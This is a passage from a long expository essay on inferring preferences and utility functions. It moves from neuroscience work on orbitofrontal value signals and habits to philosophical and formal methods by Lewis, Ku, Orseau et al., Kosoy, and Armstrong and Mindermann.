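Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory produced much of this evidence. Switching off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex has given mixed results. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off an area on its outer side in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, the exchange rate between juices changed erratically and choices became less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), switching off the inner part had no effect on such choices. The two results are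 compatible because they concern different areas. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need any part of the region when they have experienced the values directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task or environment, which helps to predict many things, including value.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists three other brain regions that have value signals, and interfering with any of them also affects decisions. If the brain has a utility component, it may be spread over several regions.

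### Whether the signals are values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values to make choices. By value they mean a single number for how much an item is worth, which is on the same scale for every kind of good and doesn't depend on the other options. They accept that the brain may be able to compute such numbers when it needs to. Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they had these numbers. Milton Friedman compared such people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without knowing any geometry. Hayden and Niv think neuroeconomists have turned this "as if" claim into a claim about neurons without enough evidence.

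A valuable offer also attracts attention, raises arousal and makes the animal move faster, so neurons that follow any of these will appear to follow value. Neurons that appear to follow value might also represent what the offer is. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis used a computer to identify, from the activity of a monkey's neurons, which of four amounts of juice was on offer, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. They could also have done this if each amount had its own arbitrary pattern of activity. In such a code, some neurons would happen to fire most for the largest amount and others for the smallest. Recordings do show neurons of both kinds, and a majority with no relation to value.

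Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value or identity. Experimenters would show a monkey a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, and check whether its neurons respond as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. The responses should match if the neurons encode value, but there is no reason to expect a match if they encode identity. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this. Neurons that encode the volume of juice would also pass, so the test would be more convincing with combinations of different goods.

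Hayden and Niv's other test is to change what an animal prefers without changing what the goods are worth. Directing people's attention to a snack can make them choose it more often. If neurons represent the snack's worth, their activity should stay the same when the choices change, but activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. Someone could reply that the extra attention made the snack worth more. Hayden and Niv think this reply makes the theory circular, because any change in choice can then count as a change in value. They call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", since there is no outside standard for checking a measurement of value.

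Ballesta and colleagues' stimulation results weaken the suggestion that the neurons only accompany choice. They don't solve the relativity problem, because neurons that represented preference and adapted to its range would presumably produce the same bias. This matters to someone who wants to use the signal to identify an animal's mistaken choices, because a signal that by definition agrees with every choice can't identify any as mistakes.

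### Choosing by rules of thumb

Hayden and Niv also argue that an animal can choose well without computing values. People often compare options one feature at a time and stop when a feature decides the choice. For example, someone choosing between two flats might compare rents first and take the cheaper one if the difference is more than €100, and otherwise take the larger one.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
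|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 40 m² |
| B | €980 | 50 m² |
| C | €1,060 | 60 m² |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the preferred flat is larger. But they prefer A to C, because C costs €160 more. No utility function can produce these circular preferences, because it would have to give A both a lower and a higher number than C. Such preferences would count against a value model, and so would the order in which people collect information. When people in experiments can choose what to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, whereas someone computing a total for each option would have reason to finish one option first.

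Rules of thumb can also produce signals that look like values. Honeybees choose a new home by sending out scouts. About twenty features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and checks them badly. If a site seems good enough, the scout signals its quality to the swarm, and scouts from different sites then compete to recruit more scouts. Someone who recorded these signals would find a weak correlation with the sites' overall value, although no bee ever works out that value. Hayden and Niv suggest that some neurons may be like the scouts.

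### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv prefer the alternative that the brain learns a policy directly, like the actor in an actor-critic agent. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns values ends up with estimates close to those numbers. An actor could instead end up with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Both agents get 3 drops every time, but the actor's strengths don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

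Breaking the third lever would distinguish the two agents. The agent with values would switch to the fourth at once, while the actor would have to learn again. The test works only after long training, because earlier the actor's strengths might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which still favour the fourth lever over the first two.

Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that found such a difference in people. The participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and separately which of two others gave punishments less often. They then had to choose between options from different pairs. With made-up averages, the four options might look like this:

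| Option | Average result | Result relative to its pair |
|---|---|---|
| More rewarding | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Less rewarding | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Less punishing | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| More punishing | −0.75 | −0.25 |

When people chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to take the less punishing one, although it could only lead to losses. This makes sense if they had learned to choose that option and avoid the other. The result rules out a model in which people store the average result of each option and compare those averages. A model that stores values relative to each pair, as in the last column, would produce the same mistake, so the experiment can't show that people store no values of any kind. But it is evidence against the fixed common scale that Hayden and Niv are arguing about.

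A policy learner also needs a measure of how good each result was. If an animal gets juice on one occasion and food on another, something has to determine how much each strengthens the action before it. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes such a common measure of reward, though it needn't be as consistent as an economist's. Their alternative therefore removes value from choice but leaves something like it in learning. Turner also places reward in the learning process when he discusses trained networks.

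### Habits from repetition

*Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a model of habits that doesn't use reward. In the model, doing something in a situation makes the animal more likely to do it there again, whatever the result. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues connect this idea with early psychologists such as William James and Edward Thorndike.

A simple rule of this kind moves the strength of the action just taken a tenth of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the others a tenth of the way towards 0. An action that starts at 0 reaches about 0.65 after ten repetitions in a row and 0.88 after twenty. The rule contains no term for reward. Reward affects the strengths only because a separate, goal-directed process has to make the animal act in the first place, and that process tends to repeat rewarded actions.

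This repetition model explains why people and animals in repeated-choice tasks tend to stick with their last choice even when it brought no unusual reward. To test it against a value model, an experimenter could give an animal two levers with equal reward per press but make one available more often during training. When both are available, an animal that has learned the value of each lever accurately should have no preference, while one whose habits come from repetition should favour the lever it has pressed more.

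*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) reports that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig tested their idea with a computer simulation, not on living animals. The simulation shows that repetition is enough to produce the known features of habits, but a real brain might produce them differently.

### Pressing for food the animal no longer wants

The standard test for habit is an outcome devaluation experiment. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after eating it. The rat then gets the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers anything. The experimenter withholds the food so that the rat can use only what it already knows, rather than learning during the test that pressing now leads to something bad.

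Suppose pressing delivered food 80% of the time, and the food's worth to the rat falls from 1 to −0.5. Four quantities could be driving the pressing:

| What drives the pressing | After training | In the test without food | If pressing delivers the food again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of food × its current worth | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, so it stops | It has no reason to start again |
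| A stored value for pressing | 0.8 | Still 0.8 at first, so it presses | The value falls with each bad meal |
| An action strength learned from reward | High | Still high at first, so it presses | The strength falls with each bad meal |
| A strength learned from repetition | High | Still high, so it presses | Each press maintains the habit |

If the rat stops, it must have combined a prediction about pressing with the food's new value, as an agent with a successor representation does when someone changes its reward weights. If it keeps pressing, it is acting on something it learned in training that the change in the food didn't affect. Even a rat acting on a stored value will press less as the test goes on, because the test delivers no food. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose food has lost its value with rats whose food is still attractive.

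The rat may keep pressing the lever for food that it refuses when offered. In that case, its preference about the food doesn't influence its pressing, so an observer who inferred the rat's utilities from the pressing would get the food's value wrong. The observer would get it right by watching whether the rat eats the food.

The test also can't distinguish between the last three quantities, because all of them stay the same if the food is devalued but the rat hasn't yet received the devalued food by pressing. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes insensitivity to the outcome's value as a hallmark of habits, and Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig show that a model without values is also insensitive to it. To tell repetition from a stored value, an experimenter would have to let the rat receive the devalued food after pressing. As The Brown Daily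 Herald explains, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change a habit if the habit depends on value. If it depends on repetition, some other process has to interrupt the pressing for long enough to weaken the habit.

Recordings suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex is involved in what the first row of the table describes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about the region, describes neurons that respond to a smell the animal associates with a juice, and respond less after the animal drinks its fill of that juice. These neurons therefore track the juice's current value, not only its value during training. The review also cites work indicating that the region's value neurons would be sufficient to generate value-based decisions. This partly answers Hayden and Niv, whose main claim is that other mechanisms would also be sufficient.

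### What a value signal could contain

Suppose experimenters found neurons that passed the test with combined offers, kept a stable scale after correction for range, and changed the animal's choices when stimulated. This would be strong evidence that the animal compares options on a common scale, and it would refute the claim that rules of thumb explain all its choices. But it wouldn't show that the signal was a utility. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) defines value as a combination of everything that makes a reward desirable, including its size, probability and delay, and the effort needed to get it.

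For example, an animal's liking for grape juice might be 10 units. If it expects to receive the juice half the time and has to exert 1 unit of effort, the signal would be 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Any one of three changes would lower the signal to 3: the liking falls to 8, the expected probability falls to 40%, or the effort rises to 2. Only the first is a change in how much the animal likes juice. By the test of role in the computation, the utility is the 10, which the brain would have to combine with the probability before the signal appears.

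Some of this mixing occurs. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* (2021) reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of an offer with the effort of the action already included. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's experiment avoided part of the problem because the monkeys chose between definite amounts of juice. To separate the parts in general, experimenters would have to vary the probability and the effort while keeping the juice the same, and look for neurons that respond to the juice alone. Stimulating those neurons should shift choices more when the juice is likely to arrive than when it is unlikely, since the brain would multiply the added liking by the probability.

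Even this might not capture how much an animal enjoys the juice. Hayden and Niv note that value inferred from choices covers only wanting, which psychologists distinguish from liking. A rat may also keep pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat. A signal in its brain could accurately represent the food's current worth without influencing the pressing.

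## General rules for finding the utility in any system

The neuroscientists who looked for value in the orbitofrontal cortex already knew that monkeys like juice, and the researchers who edited the maze network already knew that it had been rewarded for reaching cheese. Some philosophers and computer scientists want a rule that works without such hints and would return a system's utility function given only a complete description of the system. The oldest version of this project comes from philosophy and starts with how we define words such as "belief" and "desire".

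### Defining belief and desire by their roles

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis imagines a detective who explains a murder with a story about three people he calls X, Y and Z. He doesn't know who they are, but his story defines all three at once by how each dealt with the victim and the other two. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, they are X, Y and Z.

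Lewis thought that we define mental states in the same way, and he used a technique from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey to make this exact. First, we write down what everyone takes for granted about beliefs and desires, such as that evidence changes beliefs and that beliefs and desires together cause actions. Call this theory T(belief, desire). We then replace the two words with variables:

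∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This means that some pair of things, x and y, stands in the relations that the theory describes. "Belief" is our name for whatever x turns out to be, and "desire" is our name for whatever y turns out to be. In a person they would be brain states, and in a program they might be tables.

The method works well on the umbrella program that stores an 80% chance of rain. Suppose our theory is that evidence changes x but not y, and that the program picks the act with the largest sum of x times y. Then x is the probability table and y is the utility table, and swapping them makes the theory false. Armstrong's plan to add structural assumptions until only a preference fits is similar.

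The second poker listing is harder. The number p plays the role of a belief, and the rule to call when p is below 0.5 plays the role of a desire, but we can't tell from the definition whether p is a belief about Alice's chance of winning or Bob's. So we can know which part is the belief without knowing what it is about.

### Lewis on charity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer, two of which matter most for finding a utility function. The first, which he called "rationalization", is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons, in the sense of decision theory, for what he does. The second, "charity", is that they should be the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which means roughly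 those we would have had in his place. Other writers use "charity" for both constraints.

If Alice runs the second poker listing, both readings of p satisfy rationalization, because each makes her call sensible. Lewis's charity should then decide between them by favoring the reading that gives her the beliefs and desires we would have, but neither reading gives her both. Suppose again that p matches how often Alice has the better cards. If p stands for her own chance of winning, her beliefs are accurate but she wants to lose, which is a strange desire for a poker player. If p stands for Bob's chance, she wants money, as most players do, but she is badly wrong about his chance.

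If two interpretations ever satisfied every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. But he accepted that when no interpretation is perfect and several compromises do equally well, there might be no fact about which one is correct. Alice seems to be such a case, at least until we learn more about her than one short program.

### From a brain to a decision algorithm

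June Ku's MetaEthical.AI implements a version of this method in code. Ku combines the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Dennett's idea of predicting a system by treating it as rational. She wrote the code for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. She thinks an ordinary computer with an enormous amount of time could in principle run everything except the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, which an approximation could replace.

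Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a causal model of the brain, which specifies how each state leads to the next and what would happen if something changed one of them.
2. Consider every possible decision algorithm, described in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences.
3. For each algorithm, look for a map that translates brain states into states of the algorithm and keeps the two in step.
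4. Choose the algorithm that compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent probabilities, acts rationally on its preferences, and explains as much of the brain as possible.
5. Use the map to read the person's credences and preferences from the brain.

To state the third step exactly, let δ take a brain state to the next one, let D do the same for the algorithm, and let f be the map. Then for every brain state b,

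f(δ(b)) = D(f(b))

A translation must give the same result whether we let the brain run and then translate its state, or translate first and then run the algorithm. Suppose the 80% umbrella program gets a high barometer reading. Running the program changes its memory from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1/3 and 2/3, which we translate as a one-in-three credence in rain. If we translate first, we get an 80% credence in rain, which Bayes's rule lowers to one in three. A translation that labelled the utility table "credences" would fail, because under the algorithm those numbers would have to change with the barometer, and they don't.

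The fourth step applies charity by requiring coherent probabilities and rational action, which is close to Lewis's rationalization. Ku uses a broader form of charity in a discussion of consciousness. She thinks we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as saying false things nearly all the time if we could instead interpret them as often speaking the truth. The outline doesn't list accuracy among its main requirements, so it is less helpful with Alice than Lewis's account is.

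### Reversed signs and reversed beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair combines the negative of someone's utilities with a planner that always picks the worst option. Neither behaviour nor simplicity can rule out this pair, but Ku's rule easily can. A map can translate the umbrella program's 10 as −10 and its search for the largest sum as a search for the smallest. The two routes still agree, but the resulting agent always takes the act with the lowest expected utility, so it fails the requirement of rational action as badly as possible.

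Charity doesn't help when two readings are equally rational. A second map, f′, divides the 80% program's probabilities of rain and no rain by 1.6 and 0.4 to get its credences, and multiplies the program's utilities in those two cases by the same factors. At the start, f′ gives a 50% credence in rain. After the high reading, it divides 1/3 by 1.6 and 2/3 by 0.4, and rescales the results to credences of 1/9 and 8/9. Bayes's rule also takes a 50% credence to 1/9, so f′ passes the third step. Under both readings, the agent has coherent probabilities and maximises expected utility.

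Only compression favours f, and only if the length of the map counts, since f′ has to include the factors 1.6 and 0.4. This is a better reason to trust the stored numbers than the fact that they are stored, but f is only a few bits shorter. If the program also kept a copy of its probabilities already divided by the factors, and used that copy in most of its other calculations, the shortest description of the whole program might be the one that starts with a 50% chance of rain.

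### The greedy pair

In the greedy pair, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it was going to do and 0 for anything else. This reading makes every action perfectly rational, so the principle of charity doesn't rule it out. The requirement that a reading match the brain's causal structure would have to exclude it.

Satisfying the equation for f isn't enough to show that a system contains a utility function. For Alexander's robot, we can translate "the blue value is above the threshold" as a state in which firing has a utility of 1 and moving on has a utility of 0, and reverse the utilities for "below the threshold". The robot then fires at blue whether we run its program or maximize these utilities. A sufficiently clever map can therefore supply nearly all of a utility function, even for a machine that doesn't contain one.

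Philosophers know this problem from arguments about whether a rock carries out computations. Chalmers answers that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the physical system, with the right causes and effects even in situations that never arise. An interpreter who says that the robot assigns a utility to firing must therefore point to something in the robot that holds this utility before it fires. The result of the comparison with the threshold might qualify. If it does, the greedy reading survives, but it means only that the robot wants to shoot at whatever registers as blue.

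Wei Dai's robot has more internal steps for an interpreter to match. It predicts how its grid will look after each shot and then scores the predicted grids. The greedy reading would force an interpreter to leave these predictions and scores unexplained or put the robot's whole planning routine into the map. A reading that gives the robot beliefs about the grid and a dislike of blue cells explains them and is shorter. So requiring a match to causal structure can exclude the greedy pair when a system does a lot of computing between observation and action, as a human brain certainly does.

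However, the rule doesn't clearly allow for a system with no utility function. Ku's outline defines the brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies the requirements, and there can be a best candidate even when all of them are poor. That definition is reasonable for adult human brains, which are Ku's subject. Anyone applying the rule to robots and thermostats would have to choose a minimum standard.

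### Weighing the requirements

Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that it refuses when offered. The table compares three readings of the rat.

| Reading | Is the pressing rational? | Cost of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| It wants good food, and a separate habit makes it press | The decision algorithm doesn't cover it | Leaves some behaviour out |
| It wants good food, and also wants to press | Yes | Adds a preference |
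| It wants good food, and believes pressing will bring some | Yes, given the belief | Adds a belief at odds with its refusal of the food |

The requirement to explain as much as possible counts against treating the pressing as a habit, and the charity requirement gives no reason to doubt that a rat likes to press. The rule therefore tends to count habits as preferences. How strongly it does so depends on how we weigh the requirements against each other. Suppose the habit reading takes 1,000 bits and explains 90% of the rat's actions, while the reading with a liking for pressing takes 1,040 bits and explains 97%. Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the extra seven percentage points are worth 40 more bits. Anyone who applied it to a human brain, with its many habits and biases, would have to make this kind of decision many times.

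More facts about the rat might help to tell a desire from a habit. A rat that wanted to press the lever for its own sake should be willing to run through a maze to reach it, whereas a habit might start only when the lever is in front of the rat. Ku's method takes account of the brain's responses to all possible inputs, so it would include what the rat does in the maze. If the rat didn't bother with the maze, an interpreter could still say that it wants to press only when it is already next to the lever. Each qualification like this makes the description longer, so the habit reading eventually becomes the better one, but how soon depends on how heavily the method penalizes each extra bit.

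Ku adds a step that might remove some habits. People have standards for deciding what to value as well as what to do. She defines a person's rational utility function as the one their decision algorithm would reach if it followed those standards better and avoided changes caused by noise, bias or mere association. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes might lose that desire at this step. Because brains are messy, Ku would simulate many ways the person could develop, then combine the resulting utility functions.

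One reader noticed that the combination gave only a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't determine whether someone prefers the middle outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to rank lotteries instead. Without this correction, the result would not have been a utility function in the usual sense, because it would have lacked the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

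### Better explanations and their readers

Ku holds that the simplest systems with beliefs refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system comes to refer to outside things when its reasoning makes "the cause of this sensation" a better explanation of its behaviour than "this sensation". The same reader who doubted that preferences could be found inside a brain asked for whom the explanation would be better. Someone who knew every particle in a brain and had unlimited computing power could predict it exactly without mentioning beliefs or desires. A partial answer is that the decision algorithm is shorter than a full account of the brain, whoever reads it, though a predictor with unlimited power doesn't need a shorter account.

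The reader also described a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. We can't tell what its target temperature is until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. On Ku's view, the spring's state would refer to the same sensory state in both cases. A rule based only on the thermostat's internals would therefore miss what most people would call a difference in its goal.

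### Agents and devices

Other rules select the utility function, if any, that best explains what a system does, without locating it in a part of the system. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability, from an observer's point of view, that a system is an agent. A device turns inputs directly into outputs, while an agent chooses its outputs to serve a utility function. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola.

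AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, is an opposite case. Its policy network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but the description "it wants to win" is very short. So for Orseau and colleagues, a system that merely reacts can still be an agent.

The observer starts with a list of possible devices d and a list of possible goals u, each with a weight w. If x is everything the system has observed and y is everything it has done, then

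M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d · P(y | x, d)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u · P(y | x, u)

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The last line assumes that the observer begins with even odds. An agent with goal u takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over every ε from 0 to 1.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid that contains four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent whose goal is to reach one of the balloons, or as a device that picks its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

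| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results match what most people would say. The difference of about 6.9 for the straight path means odds of roughly 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. Even the clumsy path counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach.

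The probability that a system is an agent depends on which goals the observer considers. In a smaller example, the triangle walks ten cells down a corridor towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. Under the agent description, averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ over every ε gives 1/11, and the red balloon has a weight of 1/4, so the walk has a probability of about 1/44. Under the device description, averaging over every way of favouring one of four moves gives 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If the observer had considered 40 possible goals instead of four, with the other 39 behind the triangle, the same walk would have a probability of only 1/440 under the agent description, and the probability that the triangle is an agent would fall to 39%.

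The same thing happened in an experiment where the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3. The triangle therefore counted as an agent only if the observer had considered goals that change. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

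The formula also fails to rule out reversing the sign of the utility function when there are only two actions. Suppose a system pulls the left of two levers ten times. An agent that wants left and never makes a mistake would do this, but so would one that wants right and always makes a mistake. Since the formula gives every error rate ε the same weight, each goal gets 1/11, and the observer can't tell them apart. This matters less with four actions, because an agent that always avoids the best action could take any of the other three and so is harder to predict. Limiting ε to less than a half would solve the problem by adding an assumption of charity, namely that the agent acts on its goal more often than not.

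In the general version of the rule, the observer considers all computable devices and goals, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. A short interpreter can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device. If the interpreter takes c bits and the weights ignore running time, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. Penalising devices for their running time weakens this limit, but the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, so everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of goals to compensate, for example to 2^−2ℓ, but another observer could choose a factor other than 2.

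### Goals that few policies would serve so well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed a measure that deals better with the greedy pair. It favours a utility function U if U is simple and the system's policy π serves it far better than most policies would:

weight of U ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[ U(π′) ≥ U(π) ]

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U, and π′ is a policy drawn at random from some fixed distribution. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives each candidate a score of −log Pr − K(U).

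For example, suppose a system finds its way through a maze with 20 junctions. Each junction has two ways forward, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. If we generate random policies by tossing a coin at each junction, one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, reaches the exit. The description lengths in this table are made up.

| Candidate utility function | Length in bits | Share of random policies that do as well | Score |
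|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 8 | 2⁻²⁰ | 12 |
| Make exactly these 20 turns | 22 | 2⁻²⁰ | −2 |
| Stay away from the exit | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| Treat everything as equally good | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reach the last junction | 8 | 2⁻¹⁹ | 11 |

The second row is the greedy pair. Hardly any policy would achieve its goal as well as this one does, but the goal takes as long to describe as the policy itself. The reversed goal in the third row does even worse, because every policy avoids the exit at least as well as this one. Neither result requires looking inside the system.

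In the last row, reaching the last junction scores just one bit lower than reaching the exit, even though it is only a means to that end. If someone could describe the junction in 6 bits instead of 8, it would have the highest score, 13. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also tended to favour means over ends.

The scores also depend on the distribution from which the random policies are drawn. Suppose it makes shorter programs more likely. A program that searches for the exit might take only 15 bits, 8 for the goal and 7 for the search routine, so its probability would be around 2⁻¹⁵. The exit's score would then be about 7, and it would stay near 7 even in a maze with a million junctions, because a short program that searches for the best policy makes every good policy fairly likely.

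An earlier version of Kosoy's measure avoids this by counting computation as well as length. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

C combines a program's length with the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ are from a standard starting point, so an interpreter can't explain everything with strange beliefs. For the greedy pair, C(U) is about as large as C(π), so g is near zero. Someone still has to choose how much time and memory count relative to length. Kosoy later found a version that uses length alone, but no computable policy can be perfectly goal-directed under it.

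She conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a nearly well-defined utility function. More exactly, suppose two pairs of beliefs and utilities both explain the agent's intelligence. The best policy for one pair should then score almost as well, judged by the other pair, as the other pair's own best policy. She came to think that her formal statement of the conjecture was false, but that another version might work.

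A critic objected that two different utility functions can still share the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the aim isn't necessarily to recover the utility function, because an assistant only needs to act in a way that serves it, perhaps with more computing power than the agent has. But when the assistant can do more than the agent, the difference between candidate utility functions can matter. In the maze, an assistant that could only give directions would give the same ones, up to the final turn, to someone who wanted the exit and someone who wanted the last junction. If it could lift the person over the walls, it would have to choose between the two places, whose scores differ by one bit.

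## Whether choosing a label is a value judgement

Ku's rule and Kosoy's measure both leave some choices to the person who applies them, such as how heavily to penalise each extra bit of description. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises that an interpreter has to add "normative assumptions". The name suggests that anyone who calls part of an algorithm a preference is making a value judgement. But "labelling is normative" could mean any of three things:

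- Labelling relies on standards of rationality, because the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would make the agent's behaviour reasonable.
- Labelling depends on the observer's purpose, so the right labels for one job may be wrong for another.
- Labelling expresses a view about which of the agent's states deserve to be served, meaning that others have reason to satisfy them.

Each of these can be true without the other two. Someone who uses the principle of charity to work out that Alice wants money relies on a standard of rationality, because he assumes that she plays sensibly. A rival who hopes to take her money and a friend who hopes to help her keep it both need to know what she wants, and neither has to think that she deserves to win.

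A person's purpose can by itself affect how they label part of Alexander's robot. A technician who wants it to shoot red things might call the word "blue" in its code the goal, because that is the part to edit. Another technician, investigating why it fired at some curtains, might call the same word a sensor setting. Neither treats the robot as rational or thinks that anyone owes it anything.

Finally, someone might call a state a "preference" only if its frustration makes a creature suffer, because they think only those states deserve to be satisfied. A newborn baby's wish for warmth would then count as a preference even if the baby did nothing sensible to get warm. It would count whether the observer wanted to comfort the baby or only to study it.

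Choosing a label is a value judgement in the usual sense only if it includes a claim about what deserves to be served. An observer can compare an agent with Bayes's rule without thinking that anyone should follow the rule, just as a linguist can describe the rules of an accent without recommending them.

### Hume's gap between is and ought

The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless someone adds a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this gap, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". To infer one from the other, an observer needs a probability for each planner p:

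P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The left side is the probability of the policy π if the reward function is R, and the sum is over all planners.

Suppose a woman always pulls the left of two levers, and an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want the left or the right one. Her planner is either sensible, and picks what she wants, or reversed, and picks what she doesn't want. An observer who gives the sensible planner a probability of 0.9 will conclude, with probability 0.9, that she wants the left lever. One who gives it 0.1 will be equally confident that she wants the right lever. Watching her for longer won't correct either observer, because her choices don't change the probability that her planner is sensible.

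The observer therefore needs an extra premise, but it can be a factual claim rather than an "ought", such as "people usually pick what they want". Even someone who wished the woman harm could accept that. The comparison with Hume fits the paper because the paper is about a machine that will maximise whatever reward function it infers. In that setting, "her reward function is R" amounts to "the machine should pursue R". For someone who only wants to understand her, the premise connects one description of her to another.

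Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational. Neither kind of belief is a view about what deserves to be served. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines the term more broadly, as any assumption that can distinguish two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. By that definition, the premise that a person's planner must fit inside a skull would be normative if it excluded one of the pairs.

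In 2020, Armstrong turned from policies to the parts of an algorithm and began to call these premises "structural assumptions", because they could be about beliefs or other features of the agent as well as its values and biases. Some are nearly trivial, such as the assumption that beliefs and preferences respond to observations and influence the action selector. He expects the number of plausible labellings to fall steeply as people add more of these assumptions.

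The new name suits some of his examples better than others. We can check whether red faces and shouting are signs of anger by looking at other signs of anger. But calling a behaviour a bias means denying that it reflects what the person really wants, and someone who disapproves of the behaviour may be quicker to call it one. If someone rules out all but a few labellings by adding hundreds of verdicts like this, they have made the choice through those verdicts. Armstrong acknowledges in *Normative assumptions* that different people and cultures would answer such questions very differently.

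### Do preferences have to change slowly?

One of Armstrong's structural assumptions is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This isn't a value judgement, since people can use it to sort the parts of a program whether they admire constancy or open-mindedness.

The words "belief" and "desire" don't strictly imply that desires are more stable than beliefs. A diner can lose his desire for food within half an hour, while his belief that Paris is the capital of France lasts all his life. We could reply that his underlying preference, to eat when hungry, hasn't changed. But then we would need to know which of his desires are basic before we could use stability as a test to identify them.

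The assumption is better understood as a generalisation that people rely on when they use the words, like the common opinions about belief and desire from which Lewis built his definitions. Such a generalisation can help to assign labels even if it has exceptions, provided that we use it alongside others. The assumption that evidence bears on beliefs is closer to being part of the meaning of "belief", because we would hesitate to call something a belief if no evidence could count against it.

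Armstrong suggests measuring the effect of observations in terms of information. By one standard measure, the high barometer reading changes the 80% umbrella program's probabilities by about 0.74 bits but doesn't change its utilities. For people, the result would depend on the period. Over half an hour, the diner's appetite changes more than most of his beliefs, but over ten years, his political opinions may change more than his taste for fish. Someone has to choose the period, but that choice is about method and implies nothing about whether anyone should give the diner fish.

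### Predicting how plans will change

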